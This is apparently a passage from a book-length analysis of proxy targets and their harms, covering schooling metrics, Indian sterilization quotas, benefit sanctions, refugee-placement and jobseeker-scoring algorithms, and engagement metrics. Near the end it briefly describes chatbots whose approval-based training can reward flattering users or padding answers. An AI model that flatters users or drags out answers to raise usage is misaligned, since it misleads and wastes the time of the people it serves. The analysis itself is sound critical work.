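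One response is to combine attendance and learning in a single number. The World Bank does this with learning-adjusted years of schooling, which are the years children spend in school multiplied by their average test score and divided by a high benchmark score, 625 on the Bank's scale. If children average ten years in school and score 400, they have 10 × 400/625, or 6.4, learning-adjusted years.

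This measure is harder to raise with empty attendance, but it creates new opportunities. Take an invented country where half the pupils would score 500 and half would score 300:

| What happens | Average years in school | Average score | Learning-adjusted years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays ten years and takes the test | 10 | 400 | 6.4 |
| The weaker half leave after four years, before the test | 7 | 500 | 5.6 |
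| The weaker half stay for ten years but miss the test | 10 | 500 | 8.0 |

The measure falls when weaker pupils drop out, as it should. It rises sharply if they stay enrolled but are ill on test day. It would also rise if the country added an eleventh year of school in which nobody learned anything, as long as test scores stayed the same.

To account for missing pupils, Filmer and colleagues proposed a learning goal for everyone of a given age, whether in school or not, so that a country could not improve its result by leaving the weakest out. Even when everyone is tested, teachers can still influence what the test measures. The contractors in Texarkana taught pupils the answers, and later studies found similar behaviour on a larger scale. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for suspicious patterns of answers in Chicago's elementary schools and estimated that teachers or administrators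 cheated in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year.

Most gaming of targets is legal. *Teacher Incentives* (2003), by Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, reports an experiment in rural Kenya that offered teachers prizes if their pupils did well in exams. To discourage teachers from keeping weak pupils away, the organisers gave a low score to any pupil who missed the exams. More pupils took the exams, and scores rose while the prizes were on offer. Teachers held extra exam practice sessions, but they came to work no more often, set no more homework and did not change how they taught. The gains did not last after the programme ended.

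Asking people to read one sentence from a card has worked well as a reading test partly because nobody's income depends on the result. The sentences are short, and researchers have published several of them. If a government's aid depended on how many women could read "Farming is hard work", schools could have students memorize the sentence.

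## Health, birth-control and employment targets that pushed people into outcomes

A school can meet an enrollment target without anyone learning to read. Other targets count what people do with their own bodies or working lives, so officials who want a higher count have to get more people to do it. They can force people, make the alternatives worse, or pay them.

Forcing a person into the measured functioning removes every life without it from her capability set. Making the alternatives worse also shrinks the set, as when the invented town ended its allowances. Paying her usually enlarges the set, because she keeps her old options and gains new ones that include both the functioning and the money.

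### Sterilization quotas in India

In June 1975, Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi declared a state of emergency and suspended many civil liberties. Her government was already setting yearly sterilization targets to slow population growth. The national target for 1976–77 was about 4.3 million operations. Officials reported more than 8 million, roughly three times the previous year's figure. About three-quarters of these were vasectomies.

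The government used all three methods. It paid 150 rupees to anyone with two or fewer children who had the operation, and less to those with larger families. Several states gave teachers and other public employees quotas of people to recruit, and withheld the salaries of those who fell short. In Delhi the authorities were demolishing slums and moving the residents to new settlements. The anthropologist Emma Tarlo examined the housing files for *Unsettling Memories* (2003) and found that residents could secure a plot by having the operation or persuading somebody else to have it. Some paid poorer people to have it instead of them. In November 1976 police surrounded the village of Uttawar, in Haryana, and rounded up its men. Doctors then sterilized many of them.

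The next government appointed the Shah Commission to investigate, and the commission received complaints about 548 operations on unmarried people and 1,774 deaths linked to sterilization. The number of operations was a poor measure even of the previous government's own goal, since a vasectomy on an elderly widower counted as much as one on a young father. Counting operations also gave officials a reason to look for the people who were easiest to pressure, such as those who had just lost their homes.

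Voters removed Gandhi's government in March 1977, and fewer than a million people were sterilised the following year. After that, the programme sterilised mainly women. The central government dropped its targets in 1996, but Human Rights Watch reported in 2012 that local officials were still threatening health workers with pay cuts or dismissal if they recruited too few women. In November 2014 a surgeon in Chhattisgarh operated on 83 women in a few hours, although official guidelines allowed 30 a day. At least a dozen women died after operations in the district that week. In 2016 India's Supreme Court told the government to end mass sterilisation camps within three years.

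In the National Family Health Survey of 2019–21, 38 per cent of married women of childbearing age had been sterilized, while only 0.3 per cent relied on their husband's vasectomy. The sterilization figure combines many women who wanted no more children and were glad of the operation with others who had little chance to try anything else, or who dealt with a health worker who had a quota to meet.

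### Cash for giving birth in a clinic

Janani Suraksha Yojana, a national scheme that began in 2005, pays Indian women to give birth in a health facility. In the ten states where few women did so, it originally paid 1,400 rupees in rural areas and 1,000 in towns. It also paid community health workers for bringing women in. The government wanted to save mothers and babies, and it used births in facilities as the proxy.

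The proxy rose quickly. According to the National Family Health Survey, the share of births in facilities went from 39 per cent in 2005–06 to 79 per cent in 2015–16. Better roads and rising incomes must account for some of the increase, but evaluations agree that the payments contributed. They disagree about whether more babies survived:

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lim and colleagues (2010) | Women who received the payment and similar women who did not | 2.3 fewer deaths in the first month per 1,000 live births |
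| Powell-Jackson and colleagues (2015) | Districts that the scheme reached at different times | More use of maternity care, but no strong evidence of fewer newborn deaths |
| Andrew and Vera-Hernández (2024) | Areas with more and less capacity in their health facilities | More deaths around birth where capacity was low |

The estimate by Lim and colleagues is the most favourable and probably the least secure. Women who collected the money had managed to reach a clinic, so their families may have been better off or better organised in ways the survey missed. Randive and colleagues (2013) studied maternal deaths in nine poorer states, where the share of births in health facilities had risen from 20 to 49 per cent in five years. Districts with more facility births did not have significantly lower maternal mortality after adjusting for other differences.

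Diane Coffey's fieldwork in rural Uttar Pradesh, published in 2014, suggests why. Staff gave very poor care and focused on getting money out of the scheme. Families had little of the payment left after covering the costs of a hospital birth, and women described the experience as distressing. This is a causal failure, because the cash moved births into hospitals without providing the care that makes them safer than home.

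The scheme still gave some women a real option. Powell-Jackson and colleagues found that it increased the use of maternity services most among poorer and less educated women, who had been the least likely to be able to afford them. But they also found that some women switched from private to public facilities. Those women already had access to a clinic and gained mainly the money. A payment also doesn't enlarge everyone's options if it brings in more women than a ward's midwives can handle, because women who would have come anyway then get worse care.

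### Benefit sanctions

A benefit sanction cuts the payments of a claimant who fails to meet a condition, such as applying for jobs. Governments use sanctions to get people into work, but most sanctions are for something less serious than refusing a job. The Public Law Project (2025) calculates that 90.8 per cent of sanctions in Britain between February 2024 and April 2025 were for missing or arriving late for an interview with an adviser.

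The main official evidence for Britain is *The Impact of Benefit Sanctions on Employment Outcomes* (2023), in which the Department for Work and Pensions followed people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, between 2016 and 2019. A sanction raised the rate at which people left the benefit by 8 per cent, which would have looked like an improvement to a minister who tracked only the number of claimants. But the rate of leaving with earnings from an employer fell by 24 per cent, while the rate of leaving without such earnings rose by 86 per cent.

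When the analysts included people who took jobs while remaining on Universal Credit, they found that sanctions reduced the rate of moving into work by only 3 per cent. The larger difference was in pay. Over the six months after they left the group required to search intensively for work, sanctioned claimants earned £34 a month less than the analysts would have expected without a sanction, mostly because they earned less while in work. The analysts suggest that losing benefit makes people accept wages they would otherwise have refused. If so, sanctions made it harder for claimants to wait for a better job.

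The department at first decided not to publish the analysis, and released it after freedom of information requests and three rulings by the information regulator. In DWP's *Benefit sanctions evaluation context note, 6 April 2023* (2023), officials object that the analysis leaves out deterrence, since the threat of a sanction may lead many people who are never sanctioned to look for work, and that sanctioned claimants may differ from others in unmeasured ways. Both objections are fair. The department cites randomised trials in which conditions backed by sanctions helped people into work, and IZA World of Labor's *The impact of monitoring and sanctioning on unemployment exit and job-finding rates* likewise concludes that the threat alone can increase job entry. But when a member of the House of Lords asked for a recent assessment in late 2025, the minister pointed to the same draft report (Sherlock,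 *Social Security Benefits*, 2025). The sanctions regime had hardly changed by early 2026, according to Webster (2026).

Research from other countries is kinder to sanctions on employment, though not on the quality of jobs. Pattaro, Bailey and colleagues (2022), in *The Impacts of Benefit Sanctions*, reviewed 94 studies and counted the direction of their results:

| Outcome | Results | Increase | No clear change | Decrease |
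|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being in or entering work | 44 | 24 | 13 | 7 |
| Job stability | 14 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Job quality | 11 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Leaving benefits without a job | 36 | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| Earnings or income | 28 | 5 | 11 | 12 |
| Material hardship | 35 | 17 | 16 | 2 |

Such a tally gives a tiny effect the same weight as a large one. The better-designed studies were more likely to find a gain in employment, with 10 of 14 results positive. Randomised experiments in the United States also contradict the general pattern on earnings, with four increases and two null results. The evidence on hardship is weaker because none of it comes from an experiment or a close substitute for one.

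Two recent studies show that the effect of unemployment benefit sanctions depends on the sanction and the person. *Wirkung unterschiedlicher Sanktionen der Arbeitslosenversicherung* (Arni, Kaiser et al., 2025), an evaluation for the Swiss government, found that sanctions shortened unemployment by 6.5 days on average. Light sanctions shortened it by about 15 days, but severe ones lengthened it. Nearly all kinds pushed more people out of the labour force, and earnings and job stability were still slightly lower three years later. *Effects of Unemployment Benefit Sanctions Among Young Adults* (Harkko, Mäkinen et al., 2026) followed 52,890 unemployed people under 25 in Finland. It found that sanctions brought forward the move into work or education by 1.7 months for those with no disadvantages in the labour market, but made a negligible difference for everyone else.

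Sanctions therefore work best on people who already have other options. Targets can make this worse by rewarding staff when people leave benefits. Pattaro and colleagues cite research on Britain suggesting that short-term targets led employment services to favour the claimants who were easiest to place, and to impose inappropriately harsh sanctions to push others into dropping their claims.

### When a functioning is a proper goal

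Nussbaum argues in *Women and Human Development* (2000) that governments should aim at capabilities for adults but may aim at functionings for children. A seven-year-old cannot yet judge what reading will be worth to her, and her parents may want her to work. Compulsory schooling takes away some of her options now to give her many more as an adult. This argument is weaker where schools taught few girls to read, as in Nigeria, because a law enforcing attendance would have taken years of their childhood and given them much less in return.

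Vaccination also protects people who had no say in the decision. In a simple model of an epidemic, an infection dies out once the immune share of the population exceeds

1 − 1/R₀

where R₀ is the number of people whom one case would infect if nobody were immune. For measles a typical estimate is 15, which gives a threshold of about 93 per cent. If a tenth of parents decline, babies too young for the injection remain at risk, so a health ministry has good reason to aim at vaccination itself and not only at access to it.

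This does not justify every means the ministry might use. In *Vavřička and Others v. the Czech Republic* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a duty to vaccinate children. The authorities could fine parents and keep unvaccinated children out of nursery school, but could not vaccinate a child by force. They made refusal a worse option, within limits, to prevent harm to others.

Indira Gandhi used a similar argument for sterilization when she said that some personal rights would have to give way to the rights of the nation. But sterilization can end a person's hope of having children, while vaccination leaves nearly all of a person's plans intact. Any harm from one more birth to a particular neighbour is also far less direct than the spread of measles from one person to the next. Birth rates also fell without compulsion in the Indian state of Kerala, which relied on female education,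 health care and voluntary family planning. Sen's *Development as Freedom* (1999) compares Kerala with China under its one-child policy. Between 1979 and 1991, the average number of children per woman fell from 3.0 to 1.8 in Kerala and from 2.8 to 2.0 in China. Kerala was unusual in many ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that its methods would have worked as fast elsewhere, but it undermines the claim that only compulsion could work.

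Nussbaum argues that governments should give adults capabilities without pushing them into particular functionings, at least where their choices mainly affect themselves, because reasonable people want different lives. Someone with time for leisure may prefer to work, and a government that required everyone to play would be enforcing one view of how to live. She makes an exception for dignity, because a state should treat people with respect rather than merely give them the option of respectful treatment.

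Robeyns also treats capabilities as the usual goal for competent adults, out of respect for their differing ideas of a good life, but she allows more exceptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nussbaum thinks all capability theories share the principle that choice takes priority over achievement, while Robeyns thinks a theory can belong to the capability approach without it.

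### Paternalism, coercion and domination

Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for their own good. London and Heidari give the example of a man so absorbed in conversation that he steps onto a downtown train when he wants to go uptown. His friend drags him off. London and Heidari consider this justified because it meets four necessary conditions: the friend knows what the man would choose if he were thinking clearly, the man is missing a relevant fact, there is no time to tell him, and the means are proportionate to what he stands to lose.

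In their account, coercion occurs when a person uses force or threats to narrow someone's choices without having an independent right to do so. Domination is broader, and occurs when one person has so much power over another's circumstances or information that the second does what the first wants, whether or not it fits her own values.

They also propose a test for whether an interaction is permissible. Let v be a person's own considered ranking of lives, which may leave some pairs unranked, and let M(Q, v) be the lives in her capability set that no other available life beats. If an interaction changes Q to Q′, then

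for every b in M(Q, v), some b′ in Q′ must be at least as good as b according to v.

The Emergency sterilizations fail this test for any man who wanted more children. They were coercive, because officials had no right to make his salary or home depend on an operation, and they were clearly domination. They were hardly paternalistic, since they aimed to lower the national birth rate, not to improve his life.

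An honest offer of cash for giving birth in a clinic passes, because a woman who prefers to give birth at home can still do so on the same terms as before. The offer would become dishonest if a health worker paid for each delivery told her that a dangerous clinic was safe. London and Heidari count misrepresenting how good an option is as deception.

Benefit sanctions are harder to classify. If the government defends them as being for the claimant's own good, they will usually be unjustified paternalism, because an adviser who sees her regularly can tell her whatever she doesn't know. If they are meant to protect taxpayers, their justification depends on whether the state has a right to attach conditions to the benefit. A conditional benefit is an offer that adds to her options when compared with no benefit, but the same condition is a threat if she is already entitled to the income.

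Germany's Constitutional Court distinguished between these cases in 2019 (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, *Leistungsminderungen bei Pflichtverletzungen nach dem SGB II*, 2026). The court struck down rules that allowed jobcentres to withdraw a claimant's entire benefit, including rent and heating. But it accepted that a complete withdrawal could be justified if someone deliberately refused, without good reason, an actual and reasonable job that would support her. She could support herself by taking the job. British and American claimants may have no such alternative. Pattaro and colleagues note that a sanction can leave them with no other cash income, while many sanctioned workers in continental Europe can fall back on social assistance.

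## Algorithms that assign people by predicted jobs, costs and results

Some public bodies and hospitals use software to predict one functioning for each person, such as whether she will have a job, and base a decision about her on the prediction. The software can affect where a refugee family lives, which courses an employment office offers someone, and whether a patient gets extra nursing, although it cannot threaten anyone as an official with a sterilization quota could.

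Such software needs a number by which to rank people or places. *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) explains that single numbers are attractive because anyone can compare and check them. A measure of capabilities combines several kinds of information and may give no clear ranking. But a single number misses differences in people's circumstances. Lundgard imagines a hiring website that gives disabled candidates a fair share of its online job tests. A blind candidate still has no real chance of the job if the test doesn't work with her screen reader.

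### Placing refugees where they are likely to find work

Many governments decide where refugees live. Switzerland distributes them among its 26 cantons at random, in proportion to population, and American resettlement agencies send those without family ties wherever there is room. *Improving refugee integration through data-driven algorithmic assignment* (Bansak, Ferwerda and colleagues, 2018) proposed assigning refugees by predicted employment instead.

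The software uses records of earlier refugees' age, sex, origin, language and employment to estimate each adult's chance of having a job in each possible place. It then combines the estimates for each family and searches for the assignment of families to places that gives the highest average, within the number of families each place can take.

In the United States, the software predicted employment 90 days after arrival. That is the only outcome the agencies must report to the government, according to *Outcome-Driven Dynamic Refugee Assignment with Allocation Balancing* (2020). Few people can learn English or get a foreign qualification recognised in 90 days, so this target favours places where refugees can find work quickly. Bansak and colleagues reply that early work often predicts later work. In their Swiss data, refugees who had a job at the end of their first year were 43 percentage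 points more likely to have one at the end of their third.

For a family with two adults, whose chances of work are p₁ and p₂, they preferred to use the chance that at least one of them finds a job:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

This can work against the second adult. Suppose that in one town a husband has a 60 per cent chance of work and his wife has none, while in another town each has a 35 per cent chance. The formula gives 60 per cent for the first town and about 58 per cent for the second, so the software ranks the first town higher even though the wife has no chance of work there. Averaging the two chances gives 30 and 35 per cent, which ranks the second town higher. Bansak and colleagues also tested the average, and the Swiss authorities later chose it.

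### Two families and two towns

Neither formula includes where the family wants to live. Suppose two families have to go to two towns, each with room for one family:

| | Chance of work in Ashby | Chance of work in Belford | Wants to live in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haddad family | 50% | 60% | Ashby |
| Tesfaye family | 55% | 40% | Belford |

If both families go where they want, their average chance of work is (50 + 40)/2, or 45 per cent. If they swap towns, it is (60 + 55)/2, or 57.5 per cent, so software that maximizes employment sends each family to the town it didn't want. Both families may know their job prospects and still have good reasons to prefer the other town, such as friends in Ashby or a hospital in Belford that can treat a sick child.

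*Combining Outcome-Based and Preference-Based Matching* (Acharya, Bansak and Hainmueller, 2019) introduces a version that takes families' preferences into account. The government sets a minimum for average predicted employment. Each family in turn then gets its favourite place among those that still let the group's average reach the minimum. The Haddads and the Tesfayes both get their wish if the minimum is 45 per cent, but neither does if it is 50 per cent.

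Acharya and colleagues used real data to illustrate how their method could place refugee families and assign young children to schools. To use it for refugees, a government would have to find out where each family wants to live. In 2018, Bansak and colleagues identified the lack of systematic data on refugees' preferences as a practical barrier to earlier schemes of this kind.

A small European project, Re:Match, also uses an algorithm but takes account of what refugees and towns need and want. In 2023 it matched 78 Ukrainians in Poland with six German cities, as Celeste, Ertl and colleagues (2025) report in *Transition to Stability*. That is too few people to show how such matching affects employment.

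### Predicted gains and the Swiss trial

Bansak and colleagues estimated that their method would have raised employment from 34 to 48 per cent among refugees who arrived in the United States in the third quarter of 2016. For a Swiss group that arrived in 2013, they estimated a rise from 15 to 26 per cent. However, they calculated these gains with the same models that had chosen the locations.

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, object that this can show gains that do not exist. In this regressional failure, a place may rank first for a family because the model overestimates the family's chances there, and using the same model to evaluate the choice repeats the mistake. They simulated a refugee programme in which no assignment could do better than a random one, and the 2018 method still reported a gain of about 60 per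 cent.

The designers responded with *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* (Bansak, Paulson and colleagues, 2026), which used other methods that draw on the actual results of refugees whom the agency had happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them. These methods gave gains of 10 to 14 percentage points for the original American models, close to the old method's 13. Few refugees had been sent to the matching place, so the estimates were imprecise, and two of the three confidence intervals included zero. Most of the variants they tried gave statistically significant gains. The simulation shows that the old method can show a gain where none exists, but the reanalysis makes it unlikely that this explains the whole American gain.

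Better evidence comes from Switzerland, where the migration authority ran the first randomized trial of the idea from January 2020 to June 2023. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 2,000 cases, each a single refugee or a family. The software recommended a canton based on predicted employment for half the cases and a random canton for the other half. Both halves had the same quotas for each canton and nationality group, and neither the refugees nor the placement officers knew which method had produced a recommendation.

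Over three years, refugees placed at random worked in 22.3 per cent of months. The algorithm raised this by 2.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 4.33). The effect grew with time. In the 36th month, at least one adult was working in 47.7 per cent of the randomly placed cases, and the algorithm added 5.2 points. It also increased the share of cases in which someone had an open-ended contract, so not all the extra jobs were short-term.

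The gain for individuals in the 36th month was 4.6 points, less than half of the 11 points predicted in 2018. Bansak and colleagues attribute the shortfall to nationality quotas, which the earlier estimate had ignored, and to less detailed data, which did not include education or work experience. The pandemic probably also reduced the gain. The algorithm had no detectable effect on people placed in 2020 and 2021, when models trained on earlier years were predicting employment in a labour market where many restaurants were closed. For those placed in 2022 and 2023, it raised the share of months worked by 3.9 points, although the researchers had not planned this comparison.

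The trial's results are good for refugees' capabilities as well as their employment. Swiss officials don't normally ask refugees where they want to live, except for reasons such as close family or health, so the algorithm replaced a lottery and didn't take a choice away from them. A wage also gives a refugee options she would not have on public support. Bansak and colleagues add that someone who didn't know her own circumstances in advance would have reason to prefer the employment prospects under the algorithm.

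But all the measured benefits concern work. The authority chose to maximize months employed in the first three years, so a refugee who spends two of those years learning German and retraining as a nurse scores lower than one who goes straight into a hotel kitchen. The trial also did not measure whether people liked where they were sent. The law restricts moves between cantons, so we cannot infer how many people wanted to leave from the roughly 5 per cent of cases that had a member living outside the assigned canton within three years.

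### Scoring jobseekers in Austria

The Austrian public employment service (AMS) began developing a scoring system for jobseekers in 2016 and planned to require its advisers to use it from January 2021. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, described the system in *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023). It estimated the probability that a person would work for a certain number of days within a certain period. The estimate was based on the person's age group, sex, nationality group, education, health impairments, care duties, occupation, work history, region and time registered with the AMS. The system did not use information about motivation, debts, housing or addiction.

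The score put each person in a group with high, medium or low prospects, which determined the kinds of support and funding they could get, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. The AMS intended to concentrate its spending on the medium group, where it expected the money to do most good, because people with high prospects would probably find work anyway and people with low prospects might not find it even with help. The software only made predictions, but the AMS planned to use them to get as many people as possible into work for the money it spent.

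A prediction of who will find work does not show who would benefit most from help. Suppose a course would raise one woman's chance of a job from 50 to 60 per cent and another's from 20 to 40 per cent. The second woman would gain twice as much, but an algorithm that favours people likely to find work would rank her lower.

The model gave women lower scores than otherwise similar men. Care duties lowered women's scores further but did not affect men's, because the developers had found that these duties did not harm men's prospects. The predictions may well have been accurate, but if mothers find less work because employers avoid them or nurseries close at noon, their low scores reflect a social conversion factor that the right support could partly offset. Using the scores to withhold support would leave these women to face such obstacles without help.

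The AMS told the German weekly Jungle World that 85 per cent of the system's predictions were correct, more than for any comparable system in the European Union, and that advisers made the final decision. The AMS says more than a million people register with it each year, so a 15 per cent error rate would put about 150,000 of them in the wrong group.

*Ein Algorithmus für Arbeitslosigkeit?* (Allhutter and Mager, 2021) describes how civil rights organisations protested against the system. In August 2020 the data protection authority banned it from the start of 2021 unless the AMS could show a proper legal basis for it. A federal court lifted the ban that December, and the highest administrative court overturned that decision three years later. Eurofound (2025), an EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that the federal court again ruled for the AMS in September 2025. It found that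 advisers kept full authority over decisions. By then the AMS had deleted the data and given up the project, according to *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* on the Austrian news site VOL.AT. The case was about data protection law, so the courts did not decide whether the AMS was right to spend less on people with poor prospects.

### Health costs as a proxy for health needs

Many American hospitals run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that a large hospital used to help choose patients for its programme. The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, treatments and past costs, to predict how much her care would cost the following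 year. The hospital automatically identified patients with predicted costs in the top 3 per cent for the programme and asked doctors to consider others with above-average predicted costs.

The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 26 per cent more chronic illnesses than White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost about $1,800 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles to care such as transport, time off work, discrimination and distrust of doctors.

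Receiving medical care is a functioning, and its cost shows how much of it a person received. A patient may cost little because she is healthy or because she can't get to a clinic, just as a person may go without food because she chooses to or because she has none. The algorithm treated both kinds of patient as having little need, so sick people who had received less care were less likely to be offered more.

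Black patients made up 17.7 per cent of those above the threshold for automatic selection. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that the figure would be 46.5 per cent if Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. More accurate cost predictions would not have closed this gap, because cost was the wrong thing to predict. The gap is also not a Goodhart effect in the strict sense, because the hospital was not trying to raise costs, and costs were already a poor guide to Black patients' needs.

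Changing what the model predicted helped a great deal. The researchers trained new models on the hospital's data, one to predict costs and another to predict the number of active chronic illnesses. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group under the first model and 26.7 per cent under the second. The researchers then worked with the algorithm's manufacturer on a version that combined predictions of cost and health. In data on 3.7 million patients, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, and this version reduced that difference by 84 per cent.

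A count of illnesses is a better proxy for need, but it is still incomplete. A chronic illness appears in someone's records only after she sees a doctor, so people who never see one will still look healthy.

### Staff overrides and the strength of optimization

Designers of these systems usually defend them by comparing them with present practice and pointing out that staff can reject a recommendation. The comparison is a strong argument in Switzerland, where the alternative was a lottery. The right to reject recommendations is weaker protection. Officers in the Swiss trial followed 97 per cent of recommendations and accepted the random ones as readily as the optimized ones, so their agreement was not evidence that a placement was good. They had little reason to object, because the trial included only people whom the law allowed them to send anywhere.

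Staff can also ignore software's advice. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials, describes an earlier experiment in five Swiss regions that gave caseworkers information about which programme was most likely to help each jobseeker find work. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (2009), by Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, evaluated the experiment and found that the caseworkers largely disregarded the advice. In the American hospital, doctors' decisions about whom to enrol corrected only a small part of the algorithm's bias. The Austrian data protection authority worried that advisers with shorter appointments would adopt the scores out of routine.

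An override works best when staff know something that isn't in the software's data. A placement officer who has never spoken to the Haddads cannot know that they want to live in Ashby. Asking them would do more for their freedom than giving the officer another way to override the software.

None of these systems optimizes very hard. The Swiss software chooses among only 26 cantons, and quotas often prevent it from choosing the one it ranks highest. If its errors followed a bell curve, the largest of 26 errors would on average be about 2 standard deviations above the mean. The hospital's cut-off at the top 3 per cent is about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, well below the 4.8 for the top one in a million.

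The systems also have very few ways to raise their scores. Placement software can send a family to another town, but it cannot cut a refugee's benefits or close the local college to make her take a job sooner. This limits the damage from an incomplete objective and helps explain why the Swiss trial could raise employment without taking away any choice refugees previously had.

Designers are already working to strengthen the optimization. *Dynamic Placement in Refugee Resettlement* (Ahani, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes software, used by an American agency, that reserves places for families who have yet to arrive. In tests it achieved over 98 per cent of the employment possible with perfect foresight, compared with under 90 per cent for simpler methods. Bansak and colleagues likewise expect larger gains in Switzerland from richer data and looser quotas. Looser quotas could let the software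 send more families to the places where it predicts they will find work, whether or not they want to live there.

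## Engagement and usage metrics in AI products

The Swiss placement software makes one recommendation per case, and the authorities wait years to learn the outcome. A social media feed or a chatbot responds to the same person many times a day, and the company records each reaction within seconds. The company therefore has far more chances to raise the product's score, which is often some measure of how much people use or like it.

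### How usage becomes a target

A recommender is software that chooses which posts, videos or products to show someone. The company logs how each user reacts to each item and trains a model to predict how they will react to new ones. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of reaction to a tweet, including replying, retweeting and lingering on it for at least two minutes. When a user opens the app, the software combines its predictions for each candidate item into a score and puts the highest-scoring items at the top. The company then adds the user's reactions to the log for the next round of training.

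Usage also matters when engineers test a change. In an A/B test, the company gives a new version to a randomly chosen group of users and leaves the others with the old one. If the first group spends more time in the app or comes back more often, that counts in favour of the new version.

Developers can also include users' reactions in the reward signals they use to train chatbots. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things the company considers. Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are one indication of whether they like an answer. Before a release, OpenAI also runs a small A/B test and compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

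Each of these measures records a functioning, and none records what else the user could have done:

| Metric | What it records | A way it can rise without helping her |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | She stayed in the app | She finds it hard to stop, or the answer takes longer to reach |
| Return visits | She opened it again | Her friends have moved there, or other sources of help have closed |
| Clicks | She picked an item on the screen | The headline promised more than the article contains |
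| Thumbs-up | She approved of an answer | The answer flattered her, or she didn't notice a mistake |

Governments also measure usage by counting how many people are online. In countries that report on digital skills, the median share of people using the internet is 92 per cent, according to the UN Statistics Division. Among those users, 84 per cent have at least basic skills in communication and collaboration, 76 per cent in handling information, 72 per cent in problem solving, 59 per cent in creating content and 57 per cent in safety. If 92 per cent of a country's people are online and 57 per cent of those have basic safety skills, only about 52 per cent of the population are online and have those skills.

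Even the skill figures are based on functionings, because surveys count people as skilled if they have recently done something that requires the skill. A woman who knows how to change her privacy settings but had no reason to do so may therefore count as unskilled. Only about 100 countries have supplied any data since 2020, and the data rarely cover all five areas.

### A model of people who use more than they want

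*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a gap between use and value would remain even if a platform earned nothing from the long sessions that advertising rewards and cared only about its users' happiness, as long as it could observe only their behaviour. The paper compares the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips without knowing whether the guests loved the chips or were hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

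In their model, a user looks at one item after another. While she is still interested, each item is worth v̄ to her on average, and after each one she remains interested with probability q. Every item also costs her W, the value of what she could have been doing instead. With probability p, an item is so tempting that she goes on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content. The expected number of items in a session, T, and the expected value of the session to her, S, are

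T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the first term covers the part of the session she wanted, and the second covers what she consumes after she has had enough. If S would be negative, she stays away from the platform.

Suppose that v̄ is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8. She wants five items and gains 2 from each, so an ideal session is worth 10. The platform then makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else:

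| Moreishness, p | Items she wanted | Items after she had had enough | Session length, T | Value to her, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | – | – | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The platform observes only session length, T, which nearly triples before its most engaged user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in a case like this, the level of moreishness that produces the longest sessions gives the user exactly zero value, so she would be just as well off without the platform.

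A longer session can also be worth more to her. If p stays at 0 and the content holds her interest for nine items instead of five, the session is worth 18. The platform would record the same average of nine items in the third row of the table, where the session is worth 6.

The problem doesn't always come from temptation. Suppose p is 0, and a platform replaces five good instructional videos, each worth 3, with ten padded ones, each worth 1.5. Sessions double in length, but their net value falls from 10 to 5. A chatbot that took ten messages to give an answer it could have given in five would have a similar effect.

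Tempting content may also be better content. If v̄ rises steadily from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 1, the value of a session rises to about 11.5 near p = 0.55, then falls. Session length is a good target when no content is very tempting and all of it is about equally valuable, but a platform usually doesn't know whether it meets those conditions.

In the model, W represents the user's alternatives to the app. Kleinberg and colleagues mostly hold it at 1, but the formulas also show what happens if those alternatives get worse. With W at 1 and a moreishness of 0.95, the user stays away. If the local youth club closes and W drops to 0.5, a session becomes worth 3 more to her than anything else she could do, so she visits and looks at 24 items on average. Losing something outside the app has raised her usage from zero to more than in any row of the table.

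In the model, the user correctly predicts how a visit will go, so she never visits at an expected loss. This assumption favors platforms, because a user who underestimates how hard it will be to stop can end up worse off than if she had stayed away.

### Experiments on feeds and self-control

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's engagement ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see more like it.

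Overall, people liked the algorithm's tweets slightly more than those in the chronological set (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and they left readers with a lower opinion of that side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the engagement ranking made people spend more time on the site, even though it selected political tweets they liked less.

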